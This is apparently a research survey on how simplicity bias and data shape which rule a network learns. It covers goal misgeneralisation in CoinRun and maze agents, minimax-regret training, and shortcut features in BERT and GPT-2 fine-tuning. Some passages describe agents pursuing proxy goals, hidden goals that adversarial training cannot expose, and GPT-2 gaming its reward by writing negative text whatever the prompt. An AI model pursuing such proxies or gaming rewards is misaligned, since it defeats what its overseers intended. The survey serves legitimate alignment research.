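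Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a window of dataset sizes in which a network learns the robust rule. With less data, it relies on a shortcut such as colour or memorises the few examples it has, and with more, it exploits details of the training environments. They suggest that limiting data could sometimes work as a safeguard. This would require knowing where the window lies, and in a realistic task nobody has a separate learning curve for each rule a network might find.

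The crossover formula therefore predicts only that enough data will produce whatever rule scores best on the training distribution, which may not be the one the designers intended. If human graders make mistakes that correlate with features of the input, a long rule that predicts those mistakes will eventually beat a shorter one that gives correct answers.

### Excluding exponentially many rivals

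The 200-bit example has only two rules, but a real objective has a huge number of rivals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that excluding the simpler ones gets exponentially harder as the objective gets longer. They were discussing adversarial training, in which developers look for situations where a system might go wrong and train it on those.

The number of possible shorter rivals grows exponentially with the length of a rule's description. There are 1,023 binary strings shorter than 10 bits and more than a million shorter than 20 bits. The number of examples needed can grow more slowly, because one example can exclude many rivals at once. For example, 128 labelled examples, one for each input pattern, exclude all but one of the 2^128 Boolean functions with seven inputs.

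A standard result in learning theory, the Occam bound, covers rules in general. Take a rival that is wrong on more than a share e of cases. The chance that it gets m independent examples right is less than (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). There are at most 2^K rivals with codewords of up to K bits, so the chance that any bad one survives is less than 2^K × exp(−em). To keep this chance below d, it is enough to have

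m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e

With e and d both set to 0.01, this comes to about 69,800 examples for rules of up to 1,000 bits and about 139,000 for rules of up to 2,000 bits. Doubling the maximum length multiplies the number of rival rules by 2^1000 but only about doubles the amount of data needed. Each extra bit of length adds about 69 examples.

Simplicity bias doesn't change this conclusion. In the networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, it offset the growth in the number of functions. In any code that obeys the Kraft inequality, the rivals' total weight is at most 1, while a full rule of K bits has a weight of 2^-K. The full rule therefore needs about K bits of evidence to match that total. An example that rules out half of the remaining weight supplies one bit.

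The exponential claim is more plausible if the aim is to exclude every rival, including those that are wrong less than 1% of the time. Suppose a CoinRun agent's goal is "get the coin unless all of these twenty conditions are true", where each condition is independently true in half the levels. It behaves differently from a coin-seeking agent in only one level in a million. Setting e to one in a million in the Occam bound raises the requirement for 1,000-bit rules to about 700 million examples. Adding another condition takes only a few more bits but halves the number of levels that expose the difference. Finding those levels deliberately could also be hard, since the developers would have to know what to look for.

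However, this goal is longer than "get the coin", so simplicity bias already disfavours it. The hard cases are shorter goals that rarely conflict with the objective.

A more serious limitation of the Occam bound is that it covers only the training distribution. An agent that runs to the right makes no mistakes on the original CoinRun levels, so it passes the test for any value of e. The bound guarantees that the agent will probably do well on more levels of the same kind, but not on levels with the coin somewhere else. It also assumes that each example can reveal a wrong rule, which isn't true of the lamp and the button. The main obstacle is a lack of examples that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, and this can be just as severe for a short objective as for a long one.

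### Data needed and time needed

These calculations don't describe the order in which a single network learns things. Marty and colleagues trained a new, randomly initialised network for each dataset size until it stopped improving, so their crossover point is measured in different examples, not training steps. A network that goes through 1,000 pictures a hundred times has processed 100,000 pictures, but N is still 1,000. If a network with plenty of data ends up using shape, the experiment doesn't show whether it used colour earlier in training.

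Finding a rule can also take much longer than the amount of data would suggest. For example, a target might multiply together three of 100 inputs, each either +1 or −1. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs, and each wrong choice gives the wrong answer half the time. With 24 random examples, the chance that at least one wrong choice fits them all is less than 1%. Someone who knew the form of the rule could find it by testing every choice against those examples.

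Gradient descent doesn't search in this way. Finding one or two of the three inputs doesn't improve the predictions, so there is nothing to reinforce until all three are in place. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty by the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once before it makes further progress. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which bases each step on a small random sample of the data. They conjecture that with d inputs, the training time grows as d^2 for a leap of 1 or 2, and as d^leap for larger leaps. They proved a version of this conjecture for some functions and two-layer networks.

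The product of three inputs, x1x2x3, has a leap of 3. With 100 inputs, its training time is on the order of 100^3, or a million. The function x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has a longer formula but is much faster to learn. Its leap is only 1, because the network can learn x1 first, then x1x2, then the whole product, and its training time is on the order of 100^2, or 10,000.

This supports the argument about components and shows that dependencies can matter more than length. A proxy shorter than the base objective won't necessarily be learned first, and a long objective could be quick to learn if each part improves the score by itself.

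### Simple rules come early in many training runs

Experiments on the order of learning within a run mostly find that networks learn simple rules first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks with linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. One task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, as in the colour experiment but without the colours. Others used small photographs, for example to separate animals from objects.

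Early in training, a linear classifier could account for almost all of the network's success. The network became about as good as the best linear classifier before it learned much that a linear classifier couldn't do. In one photograph task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance at the end of this early phase. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for only 31%, so the overlap wasn't just a result of both being right about the easy pictures.

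The researchers also compared an 18-layer network with smaller networks of two, four and six layers. The smallest network's contribution levelled off first, although the stages were less distinct for the larger ones. The researchers didn't settle on a general measure of complexity and noted that the right one might depend on the data and the network. Their results support "simple first" in an intuitive sense, but don't show that the order follows description length in bits.

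Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether networks rely on simple statistics early in training. For a class of photographs, the simplest statistics are the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The researchers edited photographs to match these statistics to those of another class, for example by giving a picture of an aeroplane the pixel statistics of birds. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, networks became much less sensitive to these statistics.

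They found a similar order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated nonsense text that kept only the frequencies of individual tokens (words or parts of words), and other text that also kept the frequencies of pairs. The models' errors on the single-token text reached a first low point early in training, and their errors on the pair text reached one later. Both then rose for a while as the models learned more complicated patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the same account of early training.

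*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models change during training, suggests that networks may instead learn in this order because they learn common patterns first. Simple patterns could be more common in nature, or in the data that people collect. The crossover formula also accounts for frequency, since a pattern that helps with every example saves more bits than one that helps with a few. Experiments on natural images and text can't easily separate the effect of being short from the effect of being common.

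A small experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) comes closer to separating them. It uses four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) and four two-digit codes, which gives 256 ways to assign a code to each object. Ren trained the same network, from the same starting parameters, on each of the 256 assignments. In eight of them, one digit stands for colour and the other for shape. In another sixteen, each object also has its own code, but the codes follow no such system. Every assignment in both groups uses each object and each code once, so neither group has an advantage in frequency. The network learned the systematic codes faster.

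Ren also estimated the description length of all 256 assignments by writing a small grammar for each and compressing it. This measure doesn't depend on how fast a network learns, so it avoids the circularity of prequential coding. In the main experiment, assignments with shorter descriptions took less time to learn, with a correlation of about 0.65. The proposed explanation is that training on the blue box also changes the network's predictions for the blue circle and the red box. These side effects help if the codes are systematic, but if the codes are arbitrary, many of them are mistakes the network has to undo.

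The relationship reversed for a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained with the optimiser Adam. The correlation was about −0.5, so the network learned longer assignments faster. Simpler networks trained with Adam still showed the usual pattern. Each run also had only one correct assignment, so the results measure how fast a network learns a rule by itself, not which of two competing rules it learns first.

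### When the early rule is the general one

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied two competing rules in a single run. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what comes next in a sequence from the patterns in it. In one task, each sequence is a series of balls drawn from an urn, and the model predicts the next ball. The training sequences all come from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of colours.

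A model can memorise the mixture in every training urn, work out which urn the current balls probably came from, and predict accordingly. Or it can estimate the mixture from only the balls it has just seen. The memorising rule predicts the training sequences better, but the estimating rule is shorter because it needs no list of urns, and it also works on urns the model has never encountered.

With a moderate number of urns, the models first behaved as if using the estimating rule and later moved to the memorising rule. The researchers found the same order in two other tasks, one based on fitting lines and one on classification. In all three, the rule that came first was both simpler and more general. As training continued, the models got better at the training tasks and worse at new ones.

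Each training step used newly generated sequences, so N in these runs measures both the amount of data and the time spent training. The researchers could therefore test a version of the crossover formula within a single run. They modelled the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising as

log odds = γ N^(1−α) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

The loss gap is how much better the memorising rule predicts the training sequences. The complexity gap is based on the description lengths of the two rules, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each rule with ordinary compression software. They raised each length to a power β before taking the difference. Setting the odds to even gives

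N* = [(complexity gap) / (γ × loss gap)]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0 and β and γ are both 1, this is the crossover formula from the two-part code. If α is greater than 0, the evidence for the better rule grows more slowly than the amount of data. For example, if α is one half, doubling the complexity gap means it takes four times as much data to reach the crossover.

The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the models' behaviour, so the formula didn't predict the timing from description lengths alone. But with only these three constants for each task, the predicted balance between the two rules correlated at 0.98 or higher with the observed balance, including in runs they hadn't used for fitting. This is the best evidence that a trade-off between accuracy and length can govern the order of learning within a run, at least when there are only two serious candidates.

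It is also evidence against assuming that the first rule a network learns will be narrow. Simplicity bias favours the shorter rule, and whether that helps depends on what the rule omits. "Go right" is shorter than "get the coin" because it omits the coin, which matters outside training, while the estimating rule is shorter than the memorising rule because it omits details of the training urns, which don't matter elsewhere.

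Adding more urns delayed the move to memorising, because the list became longer. The delay grew faster than the number of urns, and in principle it could become infinite if there were so many urns that the two rules gave practically the same predictions. Making the networks wider led to more memorising. The fitted penalty for complexity fell exponentially with width, which suggests that larger models may be less biased towards short descriptions.

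## Maze and coin agents that learn the wrong goal

Agents that learn from rewards also need examples that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal before they give up the proxy, as an early experiment with the game CoinRun showed. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles on their way to the end, so their skills had carried over to the new levels and only the goal was wrong.

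An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often, because the coin may lie on the agent's route. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent on 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level even when the training coins were placed only within the rightmost 20% of it.

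The exact proxy the original agents learned is harder to identify, because "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" produce the same behaviour on every training level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, as an agent that had learned "go right" would. But the network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that picks actions. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies in the same network, so it is unclear which proxy's description length we should measure.

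In another of their experiments, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. The mice kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this lost them reward. The proxy thus survived despite scoring worse, whereas simplicity bias is often described as a tie-breaker between goals that score equally well.

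### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when examples that distinguish the true goal from a proxy are rare. In their main task, a mouse in a 13 by 13 maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The episode ends when it does so or after 128 steps. Each extra step multiplies the reward by 0.999, so shorter routes score slightly better. The true goal is "go to the cheese" and the proxy is "go to the corner".

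A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than some amount C below the best possible score for the true goal. For example, if the cheese is in the middle of the maze, a mouse could go to the corner and sit there until time runs out.

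The definition requires only one such policy because a policy can pursue the proxy and still achieve the true goal. Another mouse could visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese.

A policy's *regret* on a level is the best score any policy could get there minus its own score. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best score is 0.999^9, or about 0.991. A mouse that sits in the corner scores 0, so its regret is 0.991. The same mouse has zero regret on a level with the cheese in the corner. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy has zero regret, because none could have done better.

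### Why ordinary training can accept the proxy

Ordinary randomised training draws levels from a fixed mixture and tries to maximise the average score. It rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it could end with any policy whose average score is within a tolerance ε of the best. They adjust the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the share of distinguishing levels α. Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, training could end with a policy that pursues the proxy on every level.

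The proof constructs such a policy, which is optimal for the proxy on every level but does badly at the true goal on distinguishing levels. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.01, the policy counts as near-optimal. But if 99% of levels after training are distinguishing, and the policy falls more than 0.9 short on each, its average score will be more than 0.89 below the best possible. The tolerance represents how imperfect the training is, so longer training should make it smaller, but developers don't set it directly.

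### Training on the levels with the most regret

In *minimax regret* training, a second algorithm, the adversary, replaces the fixed mixture. It selects the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy is trained to minimize this maximum regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels with the cheese away from the corner.

By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best minimax regret also scores within ε of the best on every possible mixture of levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle be optimal on all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, so its average regret can't exceed ε on any mixture. This rules out the mouse that sits in the corner, which has a regret of 0.991, unless ε is very large. The converse also holds: a policy within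 ε of the best on every mixture must be near-optimal for minimax regret.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can select. It weakens if the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst. It can also weaken if the agent sees only part of each level, because there may then be no policy with zero regret on every level.

The adversary can't simply look for the levels with the lowest scores, because those are mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese at all. When the researchers tried this, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable with most training mixtures, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

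### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

The experiments used two more tasks. In one, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the other, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse should collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

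Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary randomised training with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored levels, which can produce many variations on a useful level. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting place but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

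Estimating regret requires the best possible score on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both calculating this score exactly and using the highest score the agent had achieved on that level, which is more realistic. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The table gives the main results as they describe them.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Ordinary randomised training | Regret-based training |
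|---|---|---|
| 0% | Learned the proxy | Learned the proxy, unless edits could create distinguishing levels |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | Learned the proxy | ACCEL with exact regret learned the true goal in all three tasks; other versions failed when the share was too low |
| 1% | Learned the true goal only in the dish task | All versions learned the true goal in the corner task |
| 10% | Began to learn the true goal in the corner and key tasks | All versions still succeeded in the corner task |

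The agents failed because they had learned the wrong goal, not because they couldn't navigate. Agents from ordinary training did well when the cheese was in the corner, and they could still find their way to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Regret-based training sometimes failed too. Prioritised level replay can reuse only levels it has already drawn, so it has few distinguishing levels to replay if they almost never come up. Some of the trained mice also did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

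The worst result was in the key task, where ACCEL with the realistic regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high score by chance. The highest score so far is therefore a poor estimate of the best possible score, and the adversary cannot detect that the agent could do better.

Training for longer helped a little. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, ordinary training was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

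### Wrong rewards and hidden goals

Both theorems assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. An adversary can't correct the error, because it calculates regret from the same reward. Suppose a faulty sensor also rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Going to the corner might then produce no regret, in which case the adversary would not favour those levels. If a fault instead gave a large reward for a harmful action on a few levels, the adversary would concentrate training on them until the agent learned to take it.

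A wrong goal can also produce no regret when the reward is correct. In Hubinger and colleagues' lamp world, where only the button turns on the lamp, every policy optimal for button presses is also optimal for lamplight. The world therefore contains no distinguishing levels, and an agent that optimally pursues either goal has zero regret. To separate the two goals, the adversary would need a level where the wire was cut or a different switch worked the lamp.

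The second theorem is about policies, and two agents that would behave identically in every available level have the same policy, whatever their goals. Minimax regret training can therefore exclude the behaviour of a corner-seeking mouse, but it can't exclude a goal that never changes behaviour on those levels. In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour couldn't show whether it was going right or going to the wall until the researchers made the wall passable.

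### Whether the corner is simpler than the cheese

Neither theorem involves simplicity. The first shows that ordinary training could end with a corner-seeking policy. Training could also end with a cheese-seeking policy, or with one that fetches the cheese from the corner but walks in circles whenever the cheese is anywhere else. The theorem doesn't predict which of these policies training will produce, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they are showing only what is possible.

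Simplicity bias is one explanation of why the mouse ends up seeking the corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent learns some proxies because it achieves them more often than the intended goal. In their version of the key task, an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, so collecting keys could be easier to learn even if its description were no shorter.

Whether the corner or the cheese takes fewer bits to specify depends on what the network has already learned. Suppose it already contains a route-finder that can head for any target. Specifying one of the maze's 169 cells takes log2(169), or about 7.4 bits. The network receives the maze as three layers, which show the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so specifying "whatever is in the cheese layer" takes only log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The cheese would then be the simpler goal. But a network at the start of training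 has no route-finder, and it can earn some reward with the very simple rule of moving up and left and ignoring the cheese layer. What the network has already learned matters even more for agents with rich world models.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a version of the corner task without inner walls, in which the cheese is in a random place on 60% of levels and in the corner on the rest. The agents typically went through three stages. At first they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Next they headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese.

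The paper measures the complexity of each stage by its *local learning coefficient*, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models where many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. The coefficient describes the set of parameter settings near the trained network whose regret is within some small tolerance of the network's own. If the coefficient is λ, halving the tolerance shrinks the volume of this set by a factor of roughly 2^λ, so specifying a setting inside it takes about λ more bits. A low coefficient means the network's parameters can vary a great deal without changing how well it does.

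Across 25 agents, the average estimated coefficient was 28 for the first stage, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. By this measure, heading for the corner is much simpler than heading for the cheese. But the coefficient describes a particular network, not a goal in the abstract. In the last stage, the coefficient slowly fell as training simplified the network, while the agent's behaviour stayed almost the same.

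The stages also depended on the task, since training instils even a simple rule only if following it earns reward. When the cheese was always in a random place, the agents did not favour the corner at any stage, and when the penalty for delay was milder, some agents skipped the second stage.

The theory gives a crossover point for an idealised Bayesian learner. It resembles the formula for the coloured digits, except that the penalty for complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes n:

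n* / ln n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in average regret)

We can use this formula to check whether complexity explains why the mice still went to the corner when 1% of levels were distinguishing. If a corner-seeker loses nearly the full reward on those levels, the difference in average regret is about 0.01. With a difference in λ of 329 − 126 = 203, the crossover comes at about 250,000 episodes. But in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner task, the mice still sought the corner after ordinary training on about 1.5 million levels, some 15,000 of them distinguishing. For the formula to predict this, the difference in λ would have to be about 1,100, more than five times the measured value.

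This comparison is rough. The mazes with inner walls are harder, so the true difference could be larger than 203. The paper proves its formula for the best policies, but applying it to an intermediate policy such as corner-seeking requires a further condition that would need to be checked. It is also unclear how closely gradient descent follows the idealised learner. Still, the calculation suggests that the mice had enough evidence to favour the cheese and that gradient descent was slow to use it. The agents in the dish task that recovered with longer training fit this explanation.

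An experiment with the dish task also separates how short a goal's description is from how easy the goal is to learn. The cheese and the dish are otherwise interchangeable as targets, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six identical layers of input showing the dish and only one showing the cheese. This made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seekers. With one layer for each, even ordinary training worked fairly well when distinguishing levels were rare. The rewards and mazes were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the network learns.

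The extra layers should hardly matter when measured in bits. They provide six equally short rules for finding the dish instead of one, which multiplies the prior weight by six, an advantage of log2(6), or about 2.6 bits. A few distinguishing levels should be enough to cancel that. A more likely explanation for their effect is that six copies of a signal together change the network's output more than one does, so gradient descent learns to use the signal sooner.

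Agents also prefer different features in different experiments, and the length of a verbal description can't explain the variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

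The researchers trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, some for one object and some for two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The choices were also fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of held-out pairs.

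"Yellow" and "line" are about equally long in English, as are "red" and "cross", so any difference in description length must come from the networks and the pictures they receive. Brown and Young also found that if earlier training had taught an agent to value one feature of its new target, it learned to value the other feature much less than it otherwise would have.

Prequential coding, the method used for the coloured digits, could compare the corner and the cheese more directly. Researchers would place the cheese at random, so that its position no longer indicated where the corner was. They would train one network to predict the best move towards the corner and another the best move towards the cheese, and compare how many extra bits each needed before it had learned the rule. Repeating the test with networks that could already navigate to any target would show how much of the corner's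 advantage comes from having to learn navigation at the same time.

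## Language models choosing between easy and hard features

Researchers have made this kind of comparison in language models. Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of a particular task. Before fine-tuning, the model already represents many features of a sentence, such as which words it contains and who is doing what to whom. Researchers can measure how many bits each feature takes to specify given the pretrained model, and then see which feature the fine-tuned model uses.

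### Measuring features with probes

Fine-tuned models often rely on a crude feature even though they represent a better one. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another. It accepts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because both sentences contain the same words. This shortcut was right for 90% of the training examples with such an overlap. Yet a classifier can tell who is following whom from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy.

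The researchers suspected that the better feature was harder for the model to extract. To test this, they trained *probes*, classifiers that each detect a single feature, and measured them with prequential coding, which counts the bits needed to send the labels while the probe is still learning. A probe's final accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty because, with enough examples, a probe can often learn a hard-to-extract feature almost perfectly. Each probe starts from the pretrained model, so its code length is conditional on everything the model learned in pretraining.

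They then tested the features against each other in 20 datasets. In each, a target feature always gives the right label, and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. One task is to recognise grammatical sentences containing words like "ever", which need a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't. The spurious feature is the presence of any negation word. The second sentence is a distinguishing example because it has the spurious feature without the target. They started with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither, and introduced distinguishing examples at seven rates from 0% to 50%.

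For each dataset, they recorded the lowest rate of distinguishing sentences at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect. They compared this rate with the code length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target, a ratio that is high when the target is relatively easy to extract. Models needed fewer distinguishing sentences when the ratio was higher, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature, models learned to use it even if no training sentence distinguished the two. BERT and T5 could also learn every target feature when it was the only one available, so their failures came from competition with the spurious feature.

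These results are circular in the same way as the experiment with coloured digits, because the probe and the fine-tuned model start from the same network and learn from similar sentences. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that a short code causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by giving a model extra training to make a feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning the model on the main task.

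The code lengths are also unreliable as absolute numbers, so comparing them between features is more informative. In an experiment with a small network trained from scratch on sequences of numbers, the rule "the first number equals the last" had a code length of about 398,000 bits. Sending the dataset's 200,000 labels directly, at one bit each, would have taken only 200,000 bits. The code was longer because the probes had overfitted the small early batches and made confident mistakes on later ones.

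### Reinforcement learning with GPT-2

Lovering and colleagues gave their models the correct label for every sentence, whereas reinforcement learning only scores what a model produces. Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears when models are trained this way (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, 2023).

The researchers used GPT-2, a small language model that already had some training on film reviews. GPT-2 continued a review from its first few words, and a second model scored how positive the continuation was. GPT-2 earned more reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a high rating, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. A low rating followed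 by "review" was a distinguishing prompt because it had only the spurious feature, so GPT-2 should continue it negatively.

The table lists the six sentiment tasks from hardest target to easiest. The last column gives the share of training prompts that had to be distinguishing prompts before GPT-2 earned a high reward on new distinguishing prompts.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious feature | Bits for target | Ratio | Share needed |
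|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

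The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles exchanged, and the easier feature had the advantage in both. GPT-2 can easily detect a dash but can hardly count spaces. It learned to use the dash without any distinguishing prompts when the dash was the target, but when the dash was spurious, it didn't learn the right rule even with a large share of distinguishing prompts.

The 50% in the first row overstates how well GPT-2 did. At that share, half the training prompts had only the spurious feature, a quarter had neither feature and a quarter had both, so always writing negative text was right for 75% of them. GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at high shares, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. This would earn a high reward on the distinguishing prompts without using the target feature.

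Training included no prompts with only the target feature, such as a high rating without the word "review", and GPT-2's results on them were mixed. In the rating task, its reward on these prompts rose with the share of distinguishing prompts, as expected if GPT-2 was learning to use the rating. It also did well in the task with the dash as the target, even with no distinguishing prompts. In most of the other tasks, more distinguishing prompts didn't reliably lead to the right behaviour.

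One reason is that the training prompts are also consistent with the rule "write positive text if both features are present". This rule agrees with the intended one on every prompt that has both features, neither feature or only the spurious one. It is longer than the intended rule because it mentions an extra feature, so a preference for short descriptions alone would disfavour it. But a network that already relies on the spurious feature could reach it by adding a condition to what it had learned. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 did this.

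GPT-2 also needed far more evidence than the crossover formula suggests. In the rating task, the target takes 90 more bits to encode than the spurious feature. If 1% of prompts are distinguishing, a calibrated rule based on the word "review" wastes about 0.071 bits per prompt, so the crossover comes after about 1,270 prompts, 13 of them distinguishing. The training set had 24,576 prompts, about 246 of them distinguishing at that rate, and this still wasn't enough. The formula assumes that the learner receives correct labels, but GPT-2 had to learn from noisy scores which kind of text each prompt called for. The code lengths put the tasks in the right order but don't predict how much data reinforcement learning needs.

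Cruz and colleagues found similar patterns when they rewarded GPT-2 according to the toxicity of its text, and when they used a larger version of GPT-2. They didn't have the hardware to measure code lengths in the larger version, so they used those from the smaller one. They also left out runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. Both versions are tiny by current standards, and each task had only one target and one spurious feature. A real task may have hundreds of partly reliable features, including some that no one has thought to measure.

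### Pretraining changes which feature is cheap

Counting spaces is hard for GPT-2, although a programmer could write the rule in one line. Grammatical rules, by contrast, take a long time to write down, but a language model can learn them from text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined how the amount of pretraining affects a model's choice between grammatical and superficial features. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

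Their 20 tasks each paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. For example, a sentence's label might depend on whether its main verb ends in "-ing", while every sentence with such a verb also contains the word "the". After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the models on sentences where the two features disagreed. They also repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences of this kind.

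| Words in pretraining | Share of distinguishing sentences at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | The change was already under way at 0% |

The models differed clearly on a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against title case (Capital Letters At The Start Of Words). RoBERTa-base needed ten distinguishing sentences in 10,000 to use the verbs, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on the capitals but never learned to use the verbs. Even RoBERTa-base often chose the surface feature over the grammatical one when it had no distinguishing sentences.

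We can apply the crossover formula here by making both description lengths conditional on the pretrained model. In the earlier example, a rule 200 bits longer than a proxy that errs on 1% of cases needed about 2,475 examples before it gave the shorter total description. If pretraining cuts the difference to 30 bits, about 370 are enough. If pretraining makes the linguistic feature the shorter of the two, it is favoured even without distinguishing examples. Marty and colleagues likewise argue that pretraining helps because the model has already learned much of the structure in its data, so a complex but robust rule takes fewer additional bits and can be learned from a smaller dataset.

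Warstadt and colleagues conclude instead that models learn to represent a feature early and learn to prefer it much later. Most of their models could learn the linguistic features when no surface feature competed with them, even after little pretraining. But a model that can learn a linguistic feature from thousands of unambiguous sentences may still need many more bits for it than for a surface feature. The extra pretraining could have reduced the number of bits the linguistic features needed, or it could have changed the model's preference between features that already needed few. The researchers didn't measure code lengths, so their results don't show which happened. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and other web text, unlike the smaller models, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its advantage.

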